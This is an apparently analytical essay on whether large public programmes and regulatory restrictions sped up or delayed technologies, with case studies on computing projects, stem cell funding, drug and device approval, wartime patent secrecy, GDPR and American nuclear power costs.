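In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. According to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), it cost ¥54.15 billion ($417 million) and employed about 100 young engineers. The engineers produced the hardware, and the IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models of "parallel inference machine", one with 512 processors.

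By then the computer industry had moved in another direction. An article hosted by San José State University argues that the project's technical approach had seemed wise in 1982, but that Japan's persistence, usually a strength, made it stick with that approach too long. But Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the original plan as relevant at the end of the project as it had been in 1982.

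The American answer was the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots and the navy software for managing battles. Roland and Shiman (2002) describe mixed results in *Strategic Computing*. The navy received two useful planning systems, speech recognition met or exceeded its targets, and new parallel computers reached practical use. But DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, and quietly replaced the goal of machine intelligence with faster computing.

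Roland and Shiman compare the initiative with Apollo. Apollo's managers were connecting components that existed or were within reach, while DARPA's needed components that researchers had yet to invent. Extra resources could therefore bring a lagging part of Apollo back on schedule. This comparison supports the usual explanation, but the initiative also suffered budget cuts in 1986 and 1987, frequent changes of leadership and at least eight attempts at a management scheme. Those problems could have damaged even a programme based on much better science.

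Neither country's programme measurably sped up progress in machine intelligence. The systems that later succeeded at speech and vision learned from large datasets, using far more compute than laboratories had in the 1980s. Computing power may therefore have been the binding constraint, which a better plan for writing logical rules would not have removed.

### Applying the rule in advance

The programmes differed greatly in size. The table gives the peak share of GDP for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the 2020 share for Warp Speed, and rough yearly averages for the others.

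| Programme | Cost at the time | Share of GDP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | 0.4% | Bomb tested in 1945 |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $19.4 billion | 0.4% | Moon landing in 1969 |
| Operation Warp Speed, 2020 | $13 billion | 0.06% | First doses on time, volume late |
| War on cancer, first three years | $1.59 billion | 0.04% | No cure |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | $1 billion | 0.002% | Useful components, no machine intelligence |
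| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | ¥54 billion | 0.001% | Working machines, little influence on the industry |

The two largest programmes succeeded and the two smallest disappointed, but size alone does not explain the results. Warp Speed and the war on cancer took similar shares of national output, and only Warp Speed came close to its goal. Vaccine developers knew which part of the virus to target and had several ways to do it, while cancer researchers did not yet understand the disease. The two computing projects are a weaker test of whether scientific understanding mattered, because they lacked both settled science and money on anything like Apollo's scale.

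An explanation helps a forecaster only if it could have been applied beforehand. Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push* recalls that Sol Spiegelman, then director of Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, did this for cancer when he compared the effort to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws. Warp Speed's managers applied a version of the same explanation when they chose vaccines. They wanted early data suggesting that a vaccine would work, a realistic chance of starting final trials by November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could reach 100 million doses by the middle of 2021. The explanation could also have been applied to Apollo in 1961, because the physics was already clear.

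It was much harder to judge whether an atomic bomb could be built before the war ended. In early 1942, American and German officials assessed roughly the same physics and reached opposite conclusions. The Americans were right about the date, but they underestimated the cost so badly that they can hardly have known how much work remained.

Experts did worse with machine intelligence. DARPA's planners thought the technologies they needed were ready. Expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists, and computer vision looked the most promising but disappointed most, while speech recognition did well. Robert Kahn, who conceived the initiative, however, believed research was unpredictable, and he resisted writing the detailed plan his director needed to win funding. The rule would have supported his caution, but he could not have used it to predict which parts of the programme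 would work.

So the rule would have given a clear and correct answer in advance for Apollo, Warp Speed and cancer, and an uncertain one for the bomb and the computing projects. Even this may overstate how well the rule predicts, because people derived it partly from these same famous cases.

American officials have since proposed crash programmes for AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the energy secretary's 2025 description of the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". In one respect, Warp Speed is the closer precedent. No company was building an atomic bomb in 1942, but several were already developing covid-19 vaccines when Warp Speed began, and several were already spending heavily on AI by 2024. When companies are already developing a technology, a public programme speeds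 it up only by the difference between when it arrives and when the companies would have delivered it alone. For Warp Speed, that difference was probably a matter of months.

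## Natural experiments on restrictions and approval rules

Scientists generally want research funding, but restrictions give them a reason to look for a way around the rule, so an estimate of the delay has to account for what they did instead. Many rules also cover a whole industry, which leaves nothing to compare it with. The most useful studies therefore concern rules that covered one narrow field or that the government lifted for only some products.

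### Limits on stem cell funding

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Extracting them destroyed embryos, and in August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines, which are stocks of cells that laboratories keep growing from one original sample. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, but only in laboratories separate from their federally funded work. No federal agency had funded such research before, so the policy was restrictive only compared with what scientists expected. The Clinton administration had invited grant applications in 2000, and the Bush administration put them on hold.

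*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect using 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells that a government review had listed as important. It counted the later papers that cited them, in the United States and elsewhere. A fall in the American share might only have reflected the general spread of science to other countries, so the study did the same count for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. No government restricted that field. American scientists had made the RNA interference breakthrough in the same year as the stem cell one, and other countries had taken up both at a similar rate until 2001. Laboratories could not easily switch between the two fields, so displaced stem cell researchers were unlikely to have added to the RNA interference count.

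By this comparison, American stem cell output was 51% below its expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007. The shortfall for 2007 alone was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, so American research recovered before the policy ended in 2009. The policy, announced in August 2001, cannot explain that year's drop, because papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election had already discouraged researchers.

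Private money and foreign partners both helped the recovery. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but other institutions did so only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, while the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State money came too late to start the recovery, because New Jersey, the first state to pay out grants, did so only in December 2005.

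By contrast, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010 and found American authors on 34% of them, compared with 34% for RNA interference and 29% for other stem cell research. The two results can be reconciled, because only 42 of the papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe early shortfall would barely change the total. State money also mattered more in the later years. States spent $250 million on the field in 2007, and from about then output rose steeply in the states that had funded it early and fell in those that never did.

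Applying the formula (1 − r)T to each period with the larger estimates, then adding the results, gives roughly 2.9 years of lost American work between 2001 and 2007. If Americans would otherwise have done a third of the world's research, and nobody elsewhere made up for the lost work, the world lost about one year's worth. The true loss was probably smaller because of leakage. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. Extra foreign research reduces the loss to the world but inflates the measured American shortfall.

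### Proof that a drug works

In 1962, Congress required American drug companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug worked. They already had to show that it was safe. Companies introduced about 42 drugs a year containing a previously unsold chemical between 1951 and 1962, and 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. If the law caused the whole drop, it prevented about five years' worth of new drugs at the earlier rate.

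Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, attributed a marked drop in drug innovation to the cost of complying with the law. The law was meant to stop people wasting money on drugs that did not work, so Peltzman compared the waste it prevented with the value of the effective drugs that patients went without. He found that the lost benefits were much larger, and that the net cost was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine summary of the work, the share of new drugs that were ineffective did not fall.

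The study's main weakness is that the law covered every new drug in the country, leaving no unaffected American drugs for comparison. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, had helped to get the law passed, but it could also have made companies and doctors more cautious even without new rules. New combinations of existing drugs were also declining before the law, from 352 a year in the late 1950s to 239 a year between 1959 and 1962. But the number of drugs based on new chemicals had been steady until then, and its sudden drop is harder to explain without the law. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, likewise judged regulation a major factor in the higher costs and risks of developing drugs, and found that innovation had become more concentrated in large companies.

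A count of new drugs also gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough. If the law mostly discouraged minor drugs, medicine lost much less than five years. If it discouraged small companies with unusual ideas, the loss could have been greater than the count suggests.

### Faster and slower approval of medical devices

Medical devices allow better comparisons, because the FDA regulates different types of device differently and sometimes changes how it regulates a given type. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device with the companies that followed it. Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. By a rough calculation, the cost of the extra delay was at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to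 market.

Stern found that approval times had little to do with a technology's novelty, although regulators might be expected to need longer to understand newer ones. Published FDA guidance seems to have mattered more, and small firms were less likely to go first, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Much of the pioneers' delay may therefore have occurred because the regulator had not decided what evidence it wanted. Writing guidance earlier could save months without lowering the standard of proof.

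Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a less strictly regulated class. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million according to an industry survey. Class II devices usually need only be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, and this route costs an average of $24 million and delays sales by ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally just register their factories.

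The FDA moved 12 types of device, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Companies found these decisions hard to predict, and the one on contact lenses took almost a decade. Rogers compared the 12 with three other groups: devices with similar histories of innovation, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified only after the study period. The main analysis excludes changes that manufacturers petitioned for. Patenting after those changes jumped as soon as the FDA announced them, and the long-run increase was more than twice as large, perhaps because companies petition when they already have promising products.

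After the 12 types moved to Class II, patent filings and submissions of new devices rose by 140 to 315% compared with the other groups. These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were low, at about eight patents and one new device a year for each type. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* gives the absolute increases from an earlier version of the study as 15 patents and 2.3 devices a year for each type.

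Patenting rose gradually and stayed high, while device submissions jumped at once. Some of the new submissions were for finished products that companies had held back because approval was so expensive. Others were probably for devices that companies already sold in Europe. In both cases there was an overhang, because the strict rule had delayed the products' arrival in American hospitals more than their invention. The slower rise in patents suggests that the rule had also held back research. If imposing a strict rule slows patenting as much as lifting one speeds it up, even the low end of the estimates implies that a type of device loses nearly six years' worth of patents for every decade it spends in Class III.

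Strict approval is meant to protect patients, and Rogers also measured its effect on safety. Moving devices to Class II had no consistent effect on serious injuries and deaths, although the preferred comparison suggests that more patients went to hospital. When the FDA moved other, lower-risk devices from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71%, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell by 32%. Safety probably improved because manufacturers could no longer defend themselves in court by citing their compliance with FDA rules. A further round of reclassification in 2015, which covered manufacturers without that defence, had no detectable effect on safety.

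The age of the technology also mattered. Moving a device type from Class III to Class II was estimated to make reported problems more severe if the type was less than about 30 years old, and less severe if it was older. All the devices in the study were established types that the FDA considered relatively safe for their class, so the results do not show what would happen if it relaxed the rules for something radically new.

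Easier approval does not always speed up innovation. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that easier approval of generic drugs (cheaper copies of existing medicines) brought in more manufacturers and lowered prices after 2017, but also discouraged innovation, because a company that develops a new drug earns less once copies arrive. The study estimates that the benefit to patients from competition outweighed the loss from reduced innovation.

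### Wartime secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret and stop work on their patent applications. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied more than 11,000 of these orders, which covered about one in 25 applications. Radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber were among the main targets. Inventors could offer their work to the government but could not appeal the orders, and those who disclosed their inventions could face two years in prison. In November 1945 the Patent Office lifted nearly all the orders at once, so researchers can see what happened after the restrictions ended.

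Secret applications from 1940 and 1941 took about two and a half years longer to become patents than others in the same field, or roughly twice as long. Gross estimates that a company with 60% of its wartime applications in a field made secret was about 15 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the early 1950s than a company with 10%. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts, which had neither other lines of work nor a customer for a secret invention.

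It is hard to tell from patents alone whether these companies stopped inventing or simply stopped applying for patents. But large companies responded less, even though they usually find it easier to rely on trade secrets, which suggests that the small ones changed their research and not just their patenting. Rebuilding a closed research programme is expensive. Companies may also have stayed away because the government kept the power to issue secrecy orders after the war and they feared new ones.

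The effect on other inventors did not last as long. Among companies without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percentage points more likely to receive later citations than those filed in 1940, which had stayed secret much longer. Gross compared each group with ordinary patents of the same age and field, so the difference does not just reflect the passage of time. The difference came mostly from citations by inventions that followed three or four years later, and it then faded, so later inventors had apparently not forgotten the secret work. Commercial use followed a similar pattern. Chemical terms that first appeared in secret patents were almost entirely missing from Du Pont's product catalogues in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were about as common as other new terms.

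The orders seem to have kept the inventions secret, as the government wanted. Technical words from the secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended. The orders' effect on the pace of whole technologies is less clear, because the most heavily restricted fields were growing quickly both before and after the war, and Gross found no similar unrestricted fields to compare them with.

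### European privacy law and mobile apps

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It required app developers to get permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let people see, correct and erase their data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

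Many apps have hardly any users, so a large fall in the number of apps need not mean a large loss. To estimate the loss, Janßen and colleagues built a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market. In the model, the law eventually reduces both total app use and the benefit to users by about a third. A fall in new apps can matter this much if developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, because some of the missing apps would have become popular. The benefit figure leaves out the value of privacy, although the law made apps less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*.

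Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no comparison group, omitted an important variable, and probably overestimated the number of apps the law drove out. If Google happened to remove neglected apps in the same months, for example, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly include those removals in the law's effect. The timing makes some effect plausible, but the estimates of a third and a half are less reliable than those for stem cells or medical devices, because those studies had comparison groups that the rules did not cover.

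### Why some restrictions lasted longer

The rules differed in what they restricted, how easily people could avoid them, and how quickly work recovered.

| Rule | What it restricted | Ways round it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell funding, 2001 | Federal research money | Donors, states, foreign partners | Mostly within six years, before the rule ended |
| Drug effectiveness, 1962 | Sale | Selling abroad first | None by 1970, with the rule still in force |
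| Strict device approval | Sale | Selling in Europe first | Submissions at once, patents over several years |
| Secrecy orders, 1940–45 | Disclosure, patents and sale | Government contracts | Follow-on work in a few years, some companies not by 1960 |
| Privacy law, 2018 | Use of data in products | Leaving the European market | Unknown, with the rule still in force |

Restrictions on sale were harder to avoid than the limit on research money. A biologist who loses a federal grant can ask a donor for help, but a company without FDA approval has no other legal way to sell a new drug to American patients. Nuclear licensing has a similar effect, since a utility cannot run a reactor without a licence. Rules on sale also reduce research, because companies spend less on products they may never be able to sell. This would explain why patenting rose after devices moved to a less regulated class, even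 though approval rules do not stop anyone from inventing.

Legal limits on research itself can be just as hard to avoid. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, whose laws or policies restricted work on human embryonic stem cells. Between 1999 and 2010, these countries contributed to 28% of the world's papers on other stem cells but only 11% of papers on embryonic stem cells. Public opposition might have reduced the research there even without legal limits. Still, the gap is far larger than any in the American totals for the decade, probably because American scientists only had to find other funding.

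When work can move abroad, a national rule delays a technology's use at home more than it delays the world's frontier. Examples include the devices that companies already sold in Europe and the American drugs that companies launched abroad first. American scientists wrote papers on embryonic stem cells with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times for other stem cell research. Wartime secrecy orders made it much harder to move work abroad, because they also restricted patent applications in other countries. The European privacy law covers apps offered to Europeans wherever the developer is based, so developers can't avoid it by relocating.

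How a field recovers after a restriction ends depends on what people did while it was in force. Companies with finished devices could submit them as soon as the FDA relaxed its rules, and biologists who had kept their laboratories could resume quickly after the gene-splicing moratorium. The companies that left radar or synthetic rubber in the 1940s had moved their staff and money elsewhere, and few returned after the secrecy orders ended.

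## Nuclear power: cost records and comparisons between countries

Nuclear power should be a good test of whether strict rules on use can stall a technology, because a utility has to supply customers at home and can hardly avoid licensing rules by building abroad. American utilities ordered no reactors for decades after 1978. By 1984 they had cancelled or indefinitely postponed all 13 reactors they had ordered since 1975, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In those years reactors also grew larger, utilities ran short of money, and demand for electricity grew much more slowly than planners had expected, so regulation, which many people blame, may not be the only cause.

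### The American record

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covers 75 reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977, a few of which were still unfinished at the time. The table gives average costs for three groups of these reactors, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if the plant were built in one night.

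| Construction began | Expected cost | Final cost | Expected time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 52 months | 91 months |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 months | 132 months |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 months | 132 months |

The final cost almost quadrupled in eight years. Including interest and price rises during construction, it rose from about $700 to $3,100. Three quarters of that increase came from using more land, labour, materials and equipment per kilowatt. Manual workers spent 3.5 hours per kilowatt on a typical plant begun in 1967, and 21.6 hours on plants due for completion between 1982 and 1985.

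Safety rules also increased over the same period. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and from 1975 its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issued "regulatory guides" on acceptable ways to design and build a reactor. The number of guides grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a 1981 book by the analyst Charles Komanoff, quoted in IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Builders had to strengthen structures, brace pipes against earthquakes and separate backup equipment so that one fire could not destroy all of it. Komanoff cites an industry estimate that the decade's changes doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity and tripled the design work. Some of the rules corrected serious oversights. For example, designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near California's San Andreas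 fault.

The number of rules does not reliably indicate their cost, though. When the Energy Information Administration used a count of regulations to predict construction costs, the count predicted them no better than the calendar date did. Regulation and the industry's experience had both grown steadily over time, so the analysis could not separate their effects.

One court ruling had an especially visible effect on reactor licensing. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court required the AEC to assess each reactor's whole environmental impact and weigh it against the alternatives. At the start of 1972, 97 reactors were waiting for a permit or licence. The AEC had issued no construction permit or full-power operating licence for about a year, according to its own account in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost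 5*. The ruling came about halfway through that year, so it explains only part of the pause.

Reviews averaged 21 months for construction permits issued in 1971 and 35 months for those issued in 1972, according to *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office. The AEC then cleared the backlog, and in 1974 it issued 13 operating licences in ten months (American Nuclear Society, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*). Reviews were down to 25 months by 1976 but lengthened again the next year. The ruling therefore seems to have delayed the plants in the queue by about a year and is hard to blame for the collapse in orders after 1974.

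Regulators also changed the requirements for plants already under construction. The equipment needed to comply could be cheap. For example, new fire rules after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama cost about $1 million per reactor, when a reactor cost more than $1 billion. The disruption to construction was often a bigger problem than the price of the equipment. If a new rule requires moving a pipe, workers may have to cut through a finished beam while other crews wait for new drawings. A 1980 survey cited by IFP found that manual workers on nuclear sites lost 5.75 hours a week to redoing work. They lost more to ordinary disorganisation, with 11 hours a week spent without the right materials or tools and another 8 lost to overcrowding or waiting for other crews.

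In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The safety changes that followed added an estimated 10% to a new plant's labour costs and 15% to its material costs. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors the year before, so the accident cannot have caused the halt, though it may well have prolonged it.

### How much of the rise came from safety rules

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, looked for the causes in detailed cost accounts. They first compared the overnight costs of 107 American plants with cumulative US nuclear capacity. The learning rate was −115%, meaning that each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost of a plant by 2.15. To check whether this average hid designs that became cheaper with repetition, they looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8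 gigawatts of capacity each (a gigawatt is roughly one large reactor). All four became more expensive, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

They then compared government cost estimates for 1976 and 1987 for one standard Westinghouse plant, divided into 61 items. The reactor model had not changed. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, accounted for 72% of the increase. In 1988 the database's managers gave many reasons for this, including new rules, designers' reactions to the rules, repeated rework and low morale. The accounts do not show how much each contributed.

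Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017. They calculated how much its dimensions, prices, wages and the speed at which workers installed steel and concrete had each added to the cost. They then used patents, journal articles and construction records to connect each change with a likely cause. About 30% of the cost increase came from safety inspections and procedures that interfered with work on site, about 40% from a decline in workers' productivity for other reasons, and about 30% from design changes.

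IFP reports this figure as at least 30% of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1988. Eash-Gates and colleagues applied it only to the increase in the direct cost of the containment building over 41 years, and they give no share for whole plants. That building made up only 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant. Even for the containment building, 30% probably understates the full effect of safety rules, because safety was also one of the motives for the design changes and may have reduced productivity indirectly.

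A 1980 study cited by IFP gave a much larger estimate, that rules from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176%. The two estimates could both be right, since they cover mostly different years and only one covers a whole plant. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) assembled the broadest set of costs, covering 58% of all the power reactors ever built. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites this dataset as evidence that licensing, regulatory delays and compulsory changes contributed significantly to rising costs. Cost data alone cannot show how large that contribution was.

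Coal-fired power stations are closer to a comparison group, because the same utilities built them in the same years, with similar workers, but without nuclear safety rules. The U.S. Department of Energy and U.S. Department of Labor's *Projections of Cost and On-Site Manual-Labor Requirements for Constructing Electric Generating Plants* (1982) puts real cost growth at 10.5% a year for nuclear plants between 1967 and 1978, and 5.4% a year for coal plants between 1972 and 1980. Over eleven years, those rates would triple the cost of a nuclear plant and raise the cost of a coal plant by 78%, leaving the nuclear plant about two thirds more expensive than if its cost had risen at the coal rate. A similar gap is implied by the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, in which nuclear costs rose more than fivefold between plants completed in 1971 and those due in the 1980s, while coal costs rose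 about threefold.

Some companies also built reactors that they intended to be the same as their own earlier ones, except for regulatory changes and some improvements in management. Florida Power & Light's second reactor at St. Lucie, completed in 1983, cost about 50% more in real terms than the first, completed in 1976. Commonwealth Edison expected its two Byron reactors to cost about 90% more than the two it had finished at Zion a decade earlier.

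These comparisons suggest that nuclear rules increased the real cost of a plant by roughly 50 to 90% over about a decade. The comparison with coal may understate the effect of regulation, because coal plants also had to meet new pollution rules. The comparisons between nearly identical plants may overstate it, because productivity was falling across the construction industry. Even at the top of the range, regulation would account for only about half of the almost fourfold increase in overnight costs, in proportional terms.

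Management and reactor size explain some of the rest. Under the same federal rules, the most expensive plant of the early 1980s, Shoreham on Long Island, cost over four times as much per kilowatt as Duke Power's McGuire plant in North Carolina. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed their own construction built reactors for about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager. The average size of newly completed reactors also rose from 604 megawatts in 1970 to 901 megawatts in 1976. Ehrlich notes that larger and more sophisticated designs raised more complicated safety questions. A 1978 MIT thesis, *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices*, attributes the frequent compulsory changes to the way the industry had chosen to commercialise reactors, rather than to inefficient regulation.

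Local politics also seems to have mattered. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) links pro-environmental politics in a state with higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had a major effect on licensing and costs, which Cohen blamed on the regulators' inability to settle certain issues.

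Estimates of the time lost to regulation differ even more than estimates of the cost. Ehrlich found that 84 reactors under construction were on average 26 months behind their original schedules. Lower demand forecasts had caused more than a quarter of the delay, financial problems nearly a fifth, and public decisions of all kinds nearly another fifth. The NRC accounted for only 40% of that last share, or about two months per reactor. The MIT thesis attributes half of all construction delay, or 15 months, to redesigns and rework that the NRC imposed.

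Ehrlich warns that dividing delays among causes depends heavily on judgement. A slow safety review may reflect weak demand, for example, because a utility that doesn't yet need the electricity has no reason to hurry. Measuring delay against the original schedule also leaves out time that utilities had already allowed for known rules. After adding delays at the licensing stage, Ehrlich concludes that new legislation could address about a third of the total, or 12 to 18 months per reactor.

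### Demand and interest rates

American electricity use grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and by 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, use in 1982 would have been about 54% higher. Utilities had planned for the earlier rate and had ordered far too many power stations. They cancelled over 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, but their spare capacity at peak demand still rose from about 21% to 33%.

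Utilities were also short of money, and in the autumn of 1974 alone they delayed at least 19 reactors for financial reasons. By 1981 their shares sold on average for only 70% of book value, so issuing new shares to pay for a reactor would have hurt existing shareholders.

Interest rates are a weaker explanation than they first appear. Nominal rates were high in the 1970s, but inflation was often higher, so the real rate on reactor loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Real rates rose sharply only after 1981, when orders had already stopped. Slow construction did add to the interest bill. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example in which the real interest rate is 5% and prices for nuclear parts and labour rise 2% faster than inflation. Under those assumptions, a plant that takes twelve years to build instead of eight costs about 14% more in real terms.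 In nominal dollars it costs about 50% more, which helps to explain the alarming figures in newspapers at the time.

Slow growth in demand explains why utilities needed fewer power stations of every kind, but not why they chose coal for most of those they still planned to build. In 1982 they expected to complete about 43 gigawatts of coal capacity between 1988 and 1991, but only 11 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, much of which they were likely to cancel. Nuclear plants had come to cost more over their lifetimes than typical coal plants, and they took much longer to build. A foreword to the OTA report calls nuclear power an option that no utility "would seriously consider".

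Demand therefore probably limited how many power stations utilities built, and cost decided which kind. With lighter regulation, many of the cancellations of the 1970s would still have happened, but utilities might have ordered some reactors instead of coal plants. Regulation probably delayed a single reactor by one to two years. It may also have helped turn a slump in the American nuclear industry into a halt of about three decades, but nobody can say how much shorter the halt would otherwise have been.

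### If early costs had kept falling

*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) makes the boldest estimate of what the world lost. Lang used the costs that Lovering and co-authors had collected to calculate separate learning rates for each country before and after its costs stopped falling. The table gives these rates per doubling of cumulative global nuclear capacity.

| Country | Before the reversal | After the reversal |
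|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% |
| France | 34% | −28% |
| Germany | 28% | −82% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% |
| India | 7% | −54% |
| South Korea | no reactors yet | 33% |

The American reversal came in the late 1960s, when utilities around the world had started building about 32 gigawatts of capacity. Lang calculated that if the early learning rates had continued until 2015, with the same number of reactors as were actually built, an American plant would have cost $349 per kilowatt that year (in 2010 dollars) instead of about $3,900. He also calculated that if construction had kept accelerating as it did early on, the world would have had 2,366 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in operation in 2015 instead of 383, enough to replace all coal-fired electricity and three quarters of gas-fired electricity. Lang estimated that this could have prevented up to 9.5 million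 deaths, mostly from air pollution.

One part of the cost estimate is much more certain than the other. World capacity doubled almost four times between the American reversal and 2015, from 32 to 497 gigawatts. At a learning rate of 23%, four doublings cut the cost by about 64%, so a final cost of $349 implies a cost of about $980 at the reversal. If American costs had stayed at $980, a reactor in 2015 would have cost a quarter of what it did. That part of the loss is documented, whatever caused it, but the further fall from $980 to $349 is an extrapolation. Industry guidelines for future reactors use a learning rate of about 6%, which would have lowered the cost only to about $770.

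There are good reasons to doubt that costs would have kept falling at 23%. The average size of American reactors receiving construction permits grew from 50 megawatts in 1963 to 814 in 1968, and large plants are usually cheaper per kilowatt than very small ones. Reactors could not grow sixteenfold again, and by the mid-1970s they had levelled off at around 1,100 megawatts. The Energy Information Administration found that by then larger size no longer reduced costs, because larger plants took longer to build. Manufacturers also lost money on some mid-1960s plants that they had sold at a fixed price, so prices may have fallen further than costs.

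The projected capacity is even less certain. Lang defends it by noting that forecasters in the 1970s expected between 913 and 1,722 gigawatts by 2000, a range that includes this scenario's 1,152. But planners at the time expected electricity demand to keep growing quickly, while Lang holds total electricity use at its actual level. The extra reactors would therefore have had to replace existing coal and gas plants much faster than demand alone required.

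Lang did not study why costs reversed, but suggests that public fear of nuclear power and the political response to it were a likely root cause. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because most of the growth in American regulatory guides came after 1971. However, reactors begun in the late 1960s took seven to nine years to build, long enough for later rules to raise their costs.

### Chernobyl

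In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. Makarin and colleagues compared growth in the number of operating reactors before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power station. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, annual growth fell by about one reactor per country, after adjusting for either national income or each country's long-term trend. In the other 19, it fell by about 0.3 reactors per country. The estimate for democracies has a wide margin of error, about 0.7 either way.

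Makarin and colleagues suggest that companies and unions with an interest in fossil fuels used public fear to turn democratic governments against nuclear power. In the United States, members of Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were more likely to vote against nuclear power after the accident, but not before it. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more speeches against it.

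Reactors open many years after utilities order them. By Lang's figures, the capacity starting construction each year peaked in 1976, and the capacity entering service peaked in 1985. Given decisions made a decade earlier, we would therefore expect openings to decline from 1986 even without the Chernobyl accident. The United States had 90 of the 294 reactors in democracies in 1985, and its utilities had ordered none since 1978. Any American reactor that opened in the late 1980s had been ordered before 1975. For the same reason, the steep rise in the number of American reactors after Three Mile Island, which Makarin and colleagues point to, does not show that the accident there had little effect.

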